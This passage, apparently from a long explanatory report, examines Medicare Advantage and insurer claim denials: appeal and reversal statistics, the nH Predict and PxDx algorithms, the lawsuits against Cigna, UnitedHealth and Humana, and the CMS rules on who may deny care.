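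Insurers reversed far fewer appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers both types of hospital. The table adds the denial and appeal rates that KFF took from the two reports. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

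| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Reversal rate | Reversals per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 |

The reversal rates differ widely, but insurers reversed a similar share of all their denials in each setting. They first refused and later approved about 8 of every 100 requests for a long-term care hospital, compared with 2 of every 100 for a nursing facility.

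NaviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers' own reviewers denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, compared with 95% of all appealed denials. The other reviewers did little better than naviHealth. NaviHealth issued about seven in every twelve denials, so if patients appealed at the same rate regardless of who denied them, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the other appealed denials.

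NaviHealth denied 73% of the requests it handled for long-term care hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation hospitals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, by the healthcare trade publication Becker's. If naviHealth does not use nH Predict for these hospitals, as UnitedHealth says, the tool cannot be the reason for naviHealth's highest denial rates.

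Insurers also refused skilled care after a hospital stay to nursing home residents more often than to other patients (40% against 11%). Some insurers said that residents could return to the home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). Others said that people with severe conditions, such as cognitive impairment, might not be able to participate meaningfully in daily therapy. Either reason may be good in a particular case, but a reviewer who applied it to nursing home residents in general could refuse a patient without asking what that patient could do. LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose income when insurers refuse admissions.

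### The denials that nobody appeals

The June 2024 data can't establish how many nursing facility denials were wrong, because patients appeal only 18 of every 100. They win about 17 of those appeals, and the other 82 denials stand without further review. If every reversal corrected a mistake and all 82 unappealed denials were correct, insurers were wrong in about 17 of the 100 cases. If half of the 82 were also wrong, the total is about 58. If the 82 were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it is about 95.

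It isn't obvious which total is closest. Doctors and families may mostly appeal the strongest cases, in which case the reversal rate overstates how often insurers are wrong. But many patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal. Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, said that appealing is "taxing on a good day" and that older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

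The national figures have the same gap. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all services that need prior authorization. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. That comes to about 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but the reversal rate has stayed above 80%.

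Reversal rates also vary between companies. In 2024, Kaiser reversed 51% of its appealed denials and Centene reversed 95.5%. Traditional Medicare reversed 28.7% of appealed prior authorization denials in 2022. The services are too different for a direct comparison, but the Medicare figure shows that appeals don't always produce high reversal rates.

A low reversal rate does not prove that an insurer's denials were right either. The insurer decides the first appeal itself, and its second reviewer may be as strict as the first. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, reports that CVS reversed 10% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, while Elevance reversed 69%. CVS had refused 80% of requests for these hospitals, the highest rate of the three largest companies, according to Becker's. CVS reversed more than 80% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals. Without the case files, nobody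 can tell whether its denials for long-term care hospitals were more accurate or its reviewers of those appeals were stricter.

### Missing documents and other reasons to reverse

AHIP responded on June 11 that the inspector general had given no reasons for the denials. According to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, by Becker's, AHIP said some could be administrative, such as when the facility was outside the network, the plan excluded the service or a document was missing. AHIP also said that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider's office sends information missing from the first request.

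Suppose a hospital requests a nursing facility stay for a patient and sends the surgeon's notes but not the physical therapist's assessment. The reviewer cannot tell whether the patient needs daily therapy, so the reviewer denies the request. The hospital appeals with the assessment, and the insurer approves the stay. The reversal is right, and the denial was defensible given the records the reviewer had. However, a phone call might have obtained the assessment without a denial.

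AHIP's other examples include denials because a facility is out of network or the plan excludes a service. An extra document would not change either fact, so most appeals against such denials should fail. Since 95% of the nursing facility appeals succeeded, few of the appealed denials could have been for these reasons. Missing documents are a more plausible explanation. For rehabilitation hospitals, however, reversal rates ranged from 14% at one company to 86% at another. Missing documents could explain that range only if companies differ greatly in how often they deny incomplete requests instead of asking for the documents.

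KFF suggests a different motive for reversals, which is to protect a plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there counts against the rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's, which left the independent reviewer with almost nothing to examine. If the insurer routinely conceded appeals, the rate could be that high whether most of the original denials were right or wrong, and patients would have received care because they appealed, regardless of medical need.

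The patient's condition can also change between the denial and the appeal. Connole reports that Yaver would require insurers to give a reason for every reversal, so that regulators could tell a bad first decision from a billing code error or a change in the patient's health. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It is running a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by plan and type of service, and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. KFF says the data will not be available for several years.

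AHIP also argued that post-acute care is often wasteful. It cited the inspector general's own 2018 estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. The estimate supports the insurers' view that a doctor's request does not prove a need. But it concerns rehabilitation hospitals, where insurers upheld more than half of the denials that patients appealed. The argument is much weaker for nursing facility requests that insurers later approved.

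A denial delays care even for patients who win on appeal. KFF puts the average delay after an initial denial at five to six days. Patients usually spend that time in hospital, where many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge. LeadingAge reports that 17% of those who appealed a nursing facility denial waited ten days or more for a decision.

### The 2022 re-examination of denied requests

Finding out how many denials were wrong requires reading the files, including those of patients who never appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for a sample of cases in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies had issued in the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible. Coding specialists checked the denials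 against the rules the insurers had cited. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to agree before the office counted the care as necessary.

An estimated 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from 9% to 19%. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019, according to KFF, but using that rate as the share of all denials that were wrong would overstate the share about sixfold.

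The same study shows that appeals correct few mistaken denials. Of every 100 denials, about 13 were wrong, and insurers had reversed about 3 of those within three months. Every patient in the sample who appealed the denial of a valid request won, but most patients whose valid requests were denied had not appealed.

These numbers also lend some support to AHIP's point about documents. In 2018, insurers reversed about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or nearly 6 in 100. If the rate was similar in 2019, only about half of the reversals involved requests that had met the rules from the start. Insurers may have reversed the rest because they received new documents or because they gave in. This estimate is rough because the 3 in 100 could be as low as 1 or nearly as high as 6.

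But a denial reversed after new documents arrive can still have been wrong when it was made. One insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later, after the provider appealed and sent more information. The physicians found that the original request already showed that the patient needed the scan. Another insurer refused a Botox treatment for incontinence, saying that records of earlier use were missing, although it already had them.

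Many of the wrong denials resulted from rules stricter than Medicare's. One medical director refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain and sciatica because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare does not require. A careful director who applied the same rule would have made the same mistake. More time would have helped in other cases, such as when the reviewer missed a document in the file.

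ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports AHIP's reply that incorrect denials often happened because CMS, which runs Medicare, had not given clear guidance. The inspector general partly agreed. In several cases, its staff could not tell whether CMS would have allowed the insurer's stricter rule. A federal rule has since barred private plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, starting with coverage in 2024, so this defence is weaker for the denials of June 2024.

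The 13% estimate has weaknesses too. The reviewers relied on records that insurers supplied, and other physicians might have judged the cases differently. The sample included purely administrative denials, so the share of wrong decisions among medical denials alone may have been higher. A physician could confirm a denial alone but needed the panel's support to call it wrong, which probably lowered the estimate. The published results also do not compare quick reviews with slow ones, or software-flagged denials with others.

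We can't use the estimate to judge the 82 unappealed nursing facility denials either, because the sample included too few nursing facility cases to estimate a rate for them. Post-acute care was one of the most common services among the wrong denials. In one case, an insurer offered home visits to a hospital patient who had bedsores and a skin infection and could stand for only a few minutes, then reversed the denial on appeal. The inspector general now plans to examine a sample of post-acute case files in depth, according to LeadingAge. If that sample includes denials that nobody appealed, the review could show how often unappealed nursing facility denials are wrong.

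### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The patients suing UnitedHealth say the company knew that nH Predict had a "90% error rate", and news reports have often repeated the figure. It appears in the first paragraph of the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which Gene Lokken's estate filed with another family. The lawyers give their basis for it in paragraph 38, where they allege, "upon information and belief", that insurers or federal judges reverse more than 90% of denials. They cite no source there, and the phrase means that their clients believe the claim but do not claim to know it first-hand.

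Read literally, the allegation is that 90% of all denials are reversed on appeal, which is impossible if, as the lawyers say elsewhere in the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The lawyers presumably meant 90% of appealed denials, which is how Healthcare Dive reported the claim. On those numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The 0.2% figure also fits the case poorly, because it comes from a KFF brief on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are separate from Medicare Advantage.

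A reversed denial is also different from an error by nH Predict. The tool predicts a number of days, so its error is the gap between the prediction and the length of stay the patient needed. Measuring that error would require data that included patients whose coverage was not cut short. A very inaccurate tool could do little harm if staff ignored it, and a tool that was off by only two days on average could still lead to many wrongful denials if staff treated its predictions as limits.

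The plaintiffs repeated the 90% claim in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) and added that insurers reverse more than 80% of prior authorization denials on appeal. That figure matches KFF's national rate for all Medicare Advantage insurers, so it is not specific to UnitedHealth or its tool. NaviHealth said the lawsuit had no merit, according to The Hospitalist.

### Admission and length of stay

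The inspector general's 97% for naviHealth does not confirm the plaintiffs' figure, because it concerns requests to enter a nursing facility, while nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in one.

The plaintiffs argue that the tool affects both decisions. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that nH Predict recommends refusing admission when it calculates that a patient needs no post-acute care. LeadingAge also says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on admissions, and blames such tools for the reversals. UnitedHealth disputes this, and says coordinators had stopped using the tool in admission reviews at least thirteen months before the period covered by the inspector general's data. If that is true, the tool had no part in the decisions those data describe, and even if it is false, the published rates do not show which denials followed a prediction.

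A direct test would use the further requests that nursing facilities submit after admission, which average two to four per stay, according to LeadingAge. The inspector general did not study them. An outside contractor decides appeals when these requests are denied, so the results would depend less on an insurer's willingness to concede. Physicians could also review a random sample of stays in which insurers ended coverage, without seeing the predicted dates, and judge whether each decision was wrong. They could then check whether mistakes were more common when coverage stopped on or near the predicted date.

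### Refused bills and PxDx

Admission data are even less relevant to PxDx, which Cigna uses after treatment. Cigna estimated internally that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would be right.

A 2022 study by the HHS Office of Inspector General is a rough parallel, because it also covered refused bills. An estimated 18% of them (range 12% to 27%) met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Insurers had corrected about a third of these mistakes within three months. Most mistakes in the sample happened because staff overlooked something or systems were badly programmed. At one insurer, the software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, treated the provider as out of network and refused a $108 bill. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills.

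If 18% of the 300,000 PxDx denials from early 2022 were also wrong, that would be 54,000 claims in two months. But the rate may be different for PxDx, which covers low-cost services. The Medicare Advantage bills included radiotherapy and stays in nursing facilities, and insurers often refused those bills over paperwork. Independent physicians could produce a usable estimate for PxDx from a random sample of a few hundred denials if they could see the patients' records as well as the codes.

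## Is a doctor's signature enough in law? The lawsuits

Patients who sue over nominal review do not always have to prove that their insurer should have paid. In the lawsuits against Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, the claims that have got furthest allege that the insurers promised that doctors or clinical staff would make decisions, then left the decisions to software. Federal judges have let versions of this claim proceed against all three companies. None of the cases has reached trial, so no court has decided whether the allegation is true.

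### Cigna's promise of a medical director

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the lead plaintiff against Cigna, sued in federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on her claims and those of five other patients in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on March 31, 2025. The patients alleged that Cigna's policies promised that medical necessity would be decided "by a Medical Director", and that PxDx, the company's code-matching system, made those decisions instead.

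The patients had also alleged that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna argued that this allegation undercut their case, because if doctors were denying the claims, medical directors were making the decisions, as the plans required.

Drozd disagreed. Some ERISA plans give the company that runs them discretion to interpret their terms, and courts then accept any interpretation that does not conflict with the plain language. He did not decide whether Cigna had that discretion, because he thought its interpretation failed even this lenient test. Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He compared this to reading "total disability" so literally that only someone essentially unconscious would qualify.

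Drozd was ruling on the pleadings, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true, including that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and asked whether they would amount to a violation. Cigna says its directors do examine claims, and it can still try to prove that. But if the evidence shows that they signed without looking, Cigna will need Drozd or an appeals court to interpret the plan differently.

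Drozd also did not need to decide how much a medical director must do. The ruling leaves open whether it would be enough for a doctor to open the file for thirty seconds, which is more than pushing a button.

### California's law and ERISA

The patients also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge a business practice that breaks another law. They relied on a state rule that only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again replied that its doctors made the decisions, and Drozd again rejected the argument. He added that, on the alleged facts, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

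Cigna also argued preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, and Drozd agreed that this rule covers a claim about how Cigna processed bills. But ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. To qualify for the exemption, a law must be aimed at insurers and substantially affect how they and their members share risk.

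Drozd held that California's rule meets both conditions. The rule prevents Californians from accepting a lower premium in return for letting someone other than a licensed professional judge medical necessity. He also expected insurers that follow the rule to pay more claims, citing the patients' allegation that PxDx allowed Cigna to refuse bills it used to pay.

The exception generally does not cover self-funded plans. Drozd described the patients' plans as insured, but if their employers paid the claims themselves, Cigna could raise preemption again.

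### The claims for unpaid bills

All six patients also asked for the benefits Cigna had refused. Drozd dismissed these claims, though he allowed the patients to amend them.

Under ERISA, a patient seeking payment must identify the plan term that entitles them to it. Kisting-Leung cited one of Cigna's medical coverage policies, which treats a transvaginal ultrasound as necessary to investigate suspected pelvic disease or to screen women at increased risk of ovarian or endometrial cancer. Drozd said these policies are guidelines for deciding claims and do not necessarily match the terms of the plan. The patients also cited a promise to pay for "covered health services", which Drozd found too general.

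A denial may cite one of Cigna's coverage policies, but a patient who sues for the money must find support for the claim in a different document.

In a footnote, Drozd mentioned a remedy that the patients had not requested. A court can order an insurer to decide a claim again if the insurer used the wrong standard and the patient might be entitled to payment under the right one. This remedy would suit a patient who believes nobody read their file, because they would not first have to prove that the insurer owed the money.

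### How a patient learns who reviewed a claim

Three of the six patients lost their challenge to PxDx because they could not show that Cigna had used it on their claims. Julie Kessel, a Cigna doctor, said in a sworn declaration that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx. The letter lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. She said there were no such letters for Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill or Amanda Bredlow.

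The patients objected that parts of the declaration were vague, but they offered no evidence against it. Drozd therefore found no genuine dispute that the three claims were handled without PxDx. Unlike his ruling on the medical directors, this was a factual finding.

The patients had alleged that Cigna routinely fails to tell people when it uses PxDx. If so, the lack of a letter proves little. But a patient would need Cigna's internal records to show this, and the patients had probably not seen them yet, because Drozd ruled before holding the first scheduling conference.

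Randall Rentsch had the opposite problem. According to the complaint, Cigna sent him a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article in March 2023. He was suing over a denial from February 2018, and his plan allowed three years to sue for benefits. Drozd ruled that Rentsch was too late and refused to extend the deadline because the letter had mentioned PxDx. For the same reason, he dismissed Rentsch's claim under California law, which has a four-year limit.

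Rentsch could still sue Cigna for breaching its fiduciary duty, which includes following the plan. For this claim, ERISA allows six years from the breach or three years from the date the member actually knew of it, whichever ends first. The lawsuit began less than five and a half years after the denial. Drozd accepted that the letter might have given Rentsch the means to discover the breach, but said actual knowledge requires more.

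Kisting-Leung lost her challenge because she had no letter. Rentsch had one, which was part of the reason he lost two claims. Even a patient who notices the word "PxDx" in a letter has little reason to suspect that the doctor never opened the file.

### The Cigna case since the ruling

By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. The 2025 ruling had left Dababneh, but not Rentsch, with a claim under California law.

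Their lawyers are sharing evidence with the lawyers in *Snyder v. Cigna*, another proposed class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. Lawyers for both sides told the California court in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the two cases use the same search terms and cover the same employees' files. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses would testify only once for both cases. The first witness had testified in April, and the last corporate representative was due to testify in mid-October.

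At the end of October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026). They argued that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, because few people would hire a lawyer over a bill for a few hundred dollars. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna's reply is due on January 11, 2027. The two sides did not ask to move the trial, which the court had set for November 30, 2027.

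Drozd must decide whether the members' claims are similar enough to hear together. The allegation of nominal review makes them easier to combine, because if no medical director opened any of the files, Cigna treated every member the same way and the court can judge the process without reading 3 million medical records. Cigna could weaken that argument by showing that directors opened some files, or that the employers' plans had different terms. A claim that every denial was medically wrong would be much harder to bring for a class, since the answer could differ for each patient.

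### Why two claims against UnitedHealth survived

The patients suing UnitedHealth in *Estate of Lokken* are in Medicare Advantage, so ERISA does not apply. They faced two obstacles in Medicare law, which Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota addressed in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of February 13, 2025.

A patient who disputes a Medicare benefits decision must normally finish the government's appeals process before suing. None of these patients had done so. Tunheim held that the requirement applied to them because their complaints about nH Predict arose from denials of care, but he excused them from it.

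The plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and that it pays the few claims that get close to the final stage. If both allegations are true, hardly anyone can obtain the final decision needed to go to court. Tunheim also accepted that paying a claim later could not repair the harm to patients who went without care and then got worse or died. He was assuming, as the judge in the Cigna case had, that the allegations were true.

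Federal preemption removed most of the case. Before 2003, federal standards overrode state laws on these private plans only if the two were inconsistent. Since then, they have overridden all state laws about the plans except those on licensing and solvency. Tunheim asked whether allowing each claim would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

The judge dismissed the claim that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith as an insurer, because he would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to deny the care or to use nH Predict, and Medicare already has rules on how plans make coverage decisions. Claims under state laws in Oregon, Minnesota and California failed for the same reason. He also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment because he thought it would require a court to work out what medical payments UnitedHealth owed.

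The claim for breach of contract survived, and so did the claim that UnitedHealth had broken the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth states in its coverage documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could compare the company's conduct with that statement without applying Medicare's standards.

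The patients can therefore argue in court only that relying on nH Predict broke a promise, not that it was unreasonable. Federal rules, which Medicare's regulator can enforce, separately require a clinician to review medical denials. But if an insurer removed the promise from next year's documents, members might have no contract claim over later denials.

UnitedHealth's promise is also looser than the one in the Cigna case. NaviHealth's care coordinators are arguably "clinical services staff", so the company might have kept its promise even if a coordinator made the decision without a doctor.

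The insurers' defences also differ, with Cigna arguing that its doctors' role in PxDx met the plan's requirements and UnitedHealth maintaining that its doctors make the decisions. Tunheim wrote that UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict, though the company has since acknowledged limited use. Unless the evidence shows that medical directors simply adopted the predicted dates, the Minnesota court may never have to decide whether a signature is enough. If it does have to decide, Drozd's ruling will not bind it.

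### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth's lawyer, Pappas (2025), tried to narrow the case further by asking for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of Tunheim's ruling. Tunheim would not reconsider, but he confirmed that the patients could sue only over the terms of the coverage documents.

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors to deny nursing facility care to the named patients. It planned to seek judgment in its favour after that exchange. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) confirms. If she had agreed, UnitedHealth might have ended the case before the patients saw company-wide records.

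The two sides then disagreed about which records those would be. Elkins resolved most of the dispute on March 9, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, what the company wanted from it, who developed it, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
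| Reviews of post-acute care | Policies and training for nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators, and of medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of naviHealth's other employees |
| Money | Plans to use naviHealth for post-acute claims, and the savings expected | General figures on revenue, profit and company value |
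| Oversight | The AI review board's work on nH Predict, and government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The staff records could matter most. They should show how often managers disciplined coordinators for missing the length-of-stay target, and may show whether medical directors had a target too.

Without the source code and data, the patients' experts will find it hard to measure how accurate nH Predict is. That may matter less for the contract claim, which depends on who made the decision. If the insurer promised that clinicians would decide, it would break that promise by letting the tool decide, even if the tool were perfectly accurate.

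Elkins justified the early start date partly by citing the Senate investigation. She wrote that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But she accepted in the same order that naviHealth does not use the tool for two of the three facility types the rate covers. She was deciding which documents were relevant and made no finding about what caused the increase.

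UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of March 30. It told the court it had trouble collecting so much data, including records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Elkins extended the deadline by a month.

### The dispute over premiums

The patients also say that members paid too much for plans that promised human review. On August 10, 2026, more than a year after the deadline for changing its formal answer, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine. The doctrine bars lawsuits that challenge a price approved by a government regulator.

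Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS each year, and CMS reviews the rates. UnitedHealth Group said in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that it had learned only in April that the patients might accuse it of misleading CMS to obtain higher rates. It called that theory baseless and unrelated to the contract claims.

The patients replied in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they had alleged overpayment since their first complaint in 2023. In July 2024, they had told UnitedHealth that they would measure their losses partly by how much members had overpaid. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the defence failed because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. What UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict could therefore matter.

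Elkins allowed the new defence on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She issued no written reasons. Her decision lets UnitedHealth argue the defence but does not settle whether it applies.

The case was still at an early stage. UnitedHealth said in August that no fact witnesses had yet given depositions, the sworn testimony taken before a trial. Elkins gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had set December 31 for the request to approve a class and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, but both dates may now be pushed back.

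### The case against Humana

Humana's members make much the same allegations about nH Predict, but a different judge applied Medicare law differently. In a *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) issued on August 15, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky concluded that the contract and good-faith claims did not depend on whether Humana should have paid for anyone's care. The members said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment and received an assessment by AI. They could try to prove that without challenging a benefits decision, so they did not have to finish the Medicare appeals process first. Tunheim had held that similar claims clearly arose from the denials.

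Her approach could also produce a much larger class, because the contract and good-faith claims cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked Humana to pay for care.

The members conceded that federal law preempts three of their eight claims. Jennings let them proceed with claims for breach of contract, bad faith under the contract, unjust enrichment and fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim in the UnitedHealth case, and the wording of the two complaints may explain part of the difference. Humana's members want premiums back for a service they say they never received, while Tunheim understood the UnitedHealth claim to be about unpaid medical bills.

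The Humana case has moved slowly since then. Both sides were still exchanging documents in May 2026, according to an *Order* (2026) from the Kentucky court. A later *Order* (2026) shows that in July they jointly asked to change the timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### What the patients could win

| Case | Main surviving claims | Change to the review process | Money |
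|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA; California law | The judge confirmed that ERISA allows such an order | Patients seek restitution or Cigna's gains; the judge has not decided whether ERISA allows either |
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract and of good faith | Patients ask for an order | Overpaid premiums, or losses caused by the breach |
| Humana | Breach of contract and of good faith; unjust enrichment; fraud | Patients ask for an order | Overpaid premiums; patients also ask for punitive damages and compensation for distress |

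Cigna's members could win an order against PxDx that changes how the company reviews claims, yet still not have their old bills paid unless they revive their claims for benefits or obtain restitution. The fiduciary claim allows only "equitable" relief, which covers court orders to act or stop acting and a limited set of financial remedies, but usually not an order to pay an overdue debt. Conversely, paying one patient's benefits would not change an improper method that the insurer applied to everyone, according to an earlier appeals court decision that Drozd cited.

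In the Medicare Advantage cases, money is easier to claim, but the sums may have little to do with what a denial cost. If the promise of human review was worth $5 a month, a member would recover $60 for each year of coverage. A family that paid $40,000 for a nursing home after UnitedHealth stopped covering the stay would get the same $60. To recover the $40,000, the family would probably have to show that a proper review would have extended the stay, which means examining the patient's records. Overpayment is simpler to calculate for a large class, though UnitedHealth points out that many of its members pay no premium.

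A court that ordered Cigna to change its process would also have to define a sufficient review. If it only required medical directors to "decide", Cigna and the patients could soon be back in court over how long a doctor must spend on a file. Cigna and the employers it serves might also rewrite future plans so that they no longer promise a medical director's decision. California's rule would still apply to Californians in insured plans, but members of self-funded plans might have no right to a medical professional's judgment until they appealed.

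## What regulators and legislatures now require of reviewers

An insurer can drop a promise of human review from next year's plan documents, but it must still follow the law. The legal duties depend on the type of coverage. In Medicare Advantage, someone must review the patient's own medical information before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. In employer plans, federal rules don't require a clinician's involvement until the patient appeals. Several states have passed laws on the use of software in denials since 2024, but those laws usually don't apply to self-funded plans.

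### Who may deny care in Medicare Advantage

CMS (2023) tightened its requirements for reviewers, starting with coverage in January 2024. If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse all or part of a request for lack of medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health care professional must review it first. That person needs a current licence, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, and expertise in the field the request concerns. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required only "sufficient medical and other expertise".

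The reviewer does not have to be a physician, except in the plan's internal appeal. CMS wrote that a registered nurse could qualify, and that a physical therapist or rehabilitation nurse might have the right background to judge a request for care in a rehabilitation hospital.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted CMS to require that reviewers share the treating doctor's specialty or have a minimum number of years of training. One wanted reviewers to declare every year that they had no conflict of interest. Many insurers objected that matching specialties would cost too much. CMS let plans decide case by case what expertise is appropriate. That makes the rule harder to enforce because, as one commenter pointed out, an auditor can check a doctor's specialty against credentials but cannot readily verify "expertise in the field".

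The rule is more specific about the basis for the decision, which must include Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The history includes how well the patient can function, which matters greatly for someone recovering in a nursing home. The plan's medical director must be involved only "where appropriate".

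Commenters also told CMS that medical directors often decided without up-to-date patient data. They asked for a rule requiring directors to have access to all the relevant information the plan holds and to review it before deciding. CMS declined, answering that a plan's "staff that review requests" must review the patient's materials and that medical directors are responsible for the clinical accuracy of decisions.

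This may allow one person to read the file and another to sign the denial. Suppose a nurse with rehabilitation experience reads a patient's notes and recommends a denial, and a medical director signs it without opening the file. If the nurse qualifies as the reviewer, the plan may have complied. Jay Ken Iinuma described much the same division of work at Aetna.

Former Cigna employees described batch denials in which neither a nurse nor a doctor looked at the patient's materials. Such denials would be much harder to defend in Medicare Advantage, where CMS wrote that denials for lack of medical necessity "require the exercise of clinical judgment". But CMS set no minimum review time, so a reviewer who skims a long record for two minutes could claim to have reviewed it.

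### The 2024 guidance on algorithms

In November 2023, members of the House of Representatives urged CMS to examine how Medicare Advantage insurers used algorithms in coverage decisions, according to Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024). CMS set out its position in a memo to insurers the following February. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows insurers to use software to help make decisions but holds them responsible for ensuring that it follows the rules. A tool does not comply if it bases coverage decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes.

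The memo discusses tools that predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, though it does not name nH Predict. A plan may use such a prediction but may not end coverage on "that prediction alone". Coverage may end only when the patient no longer needs that level of care. CMS wrote that a plan can determine this only by reassessing the patient before it issues the termination notice.

If a patient's predicted stay is 17 days, her plan may review her case on day 15 because of that prediction. But it must keep paying after day 17 if she still needs daily skilled care that she can get only in the facility, no matter how many similar patients had gone home by then. If she appeals through the fast process, the plan must prove that ending coverage is correct.

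Because of the word "alone," a medical director could still see the prediction, make a brief reassessment and use the predicted date to decide a close case. The memo also does not address performance targets. NaviHealth could have had coordinators reassess every patient and put the required reassessment in each file, while still judging those coordinators by how closely stays matched the predictions.

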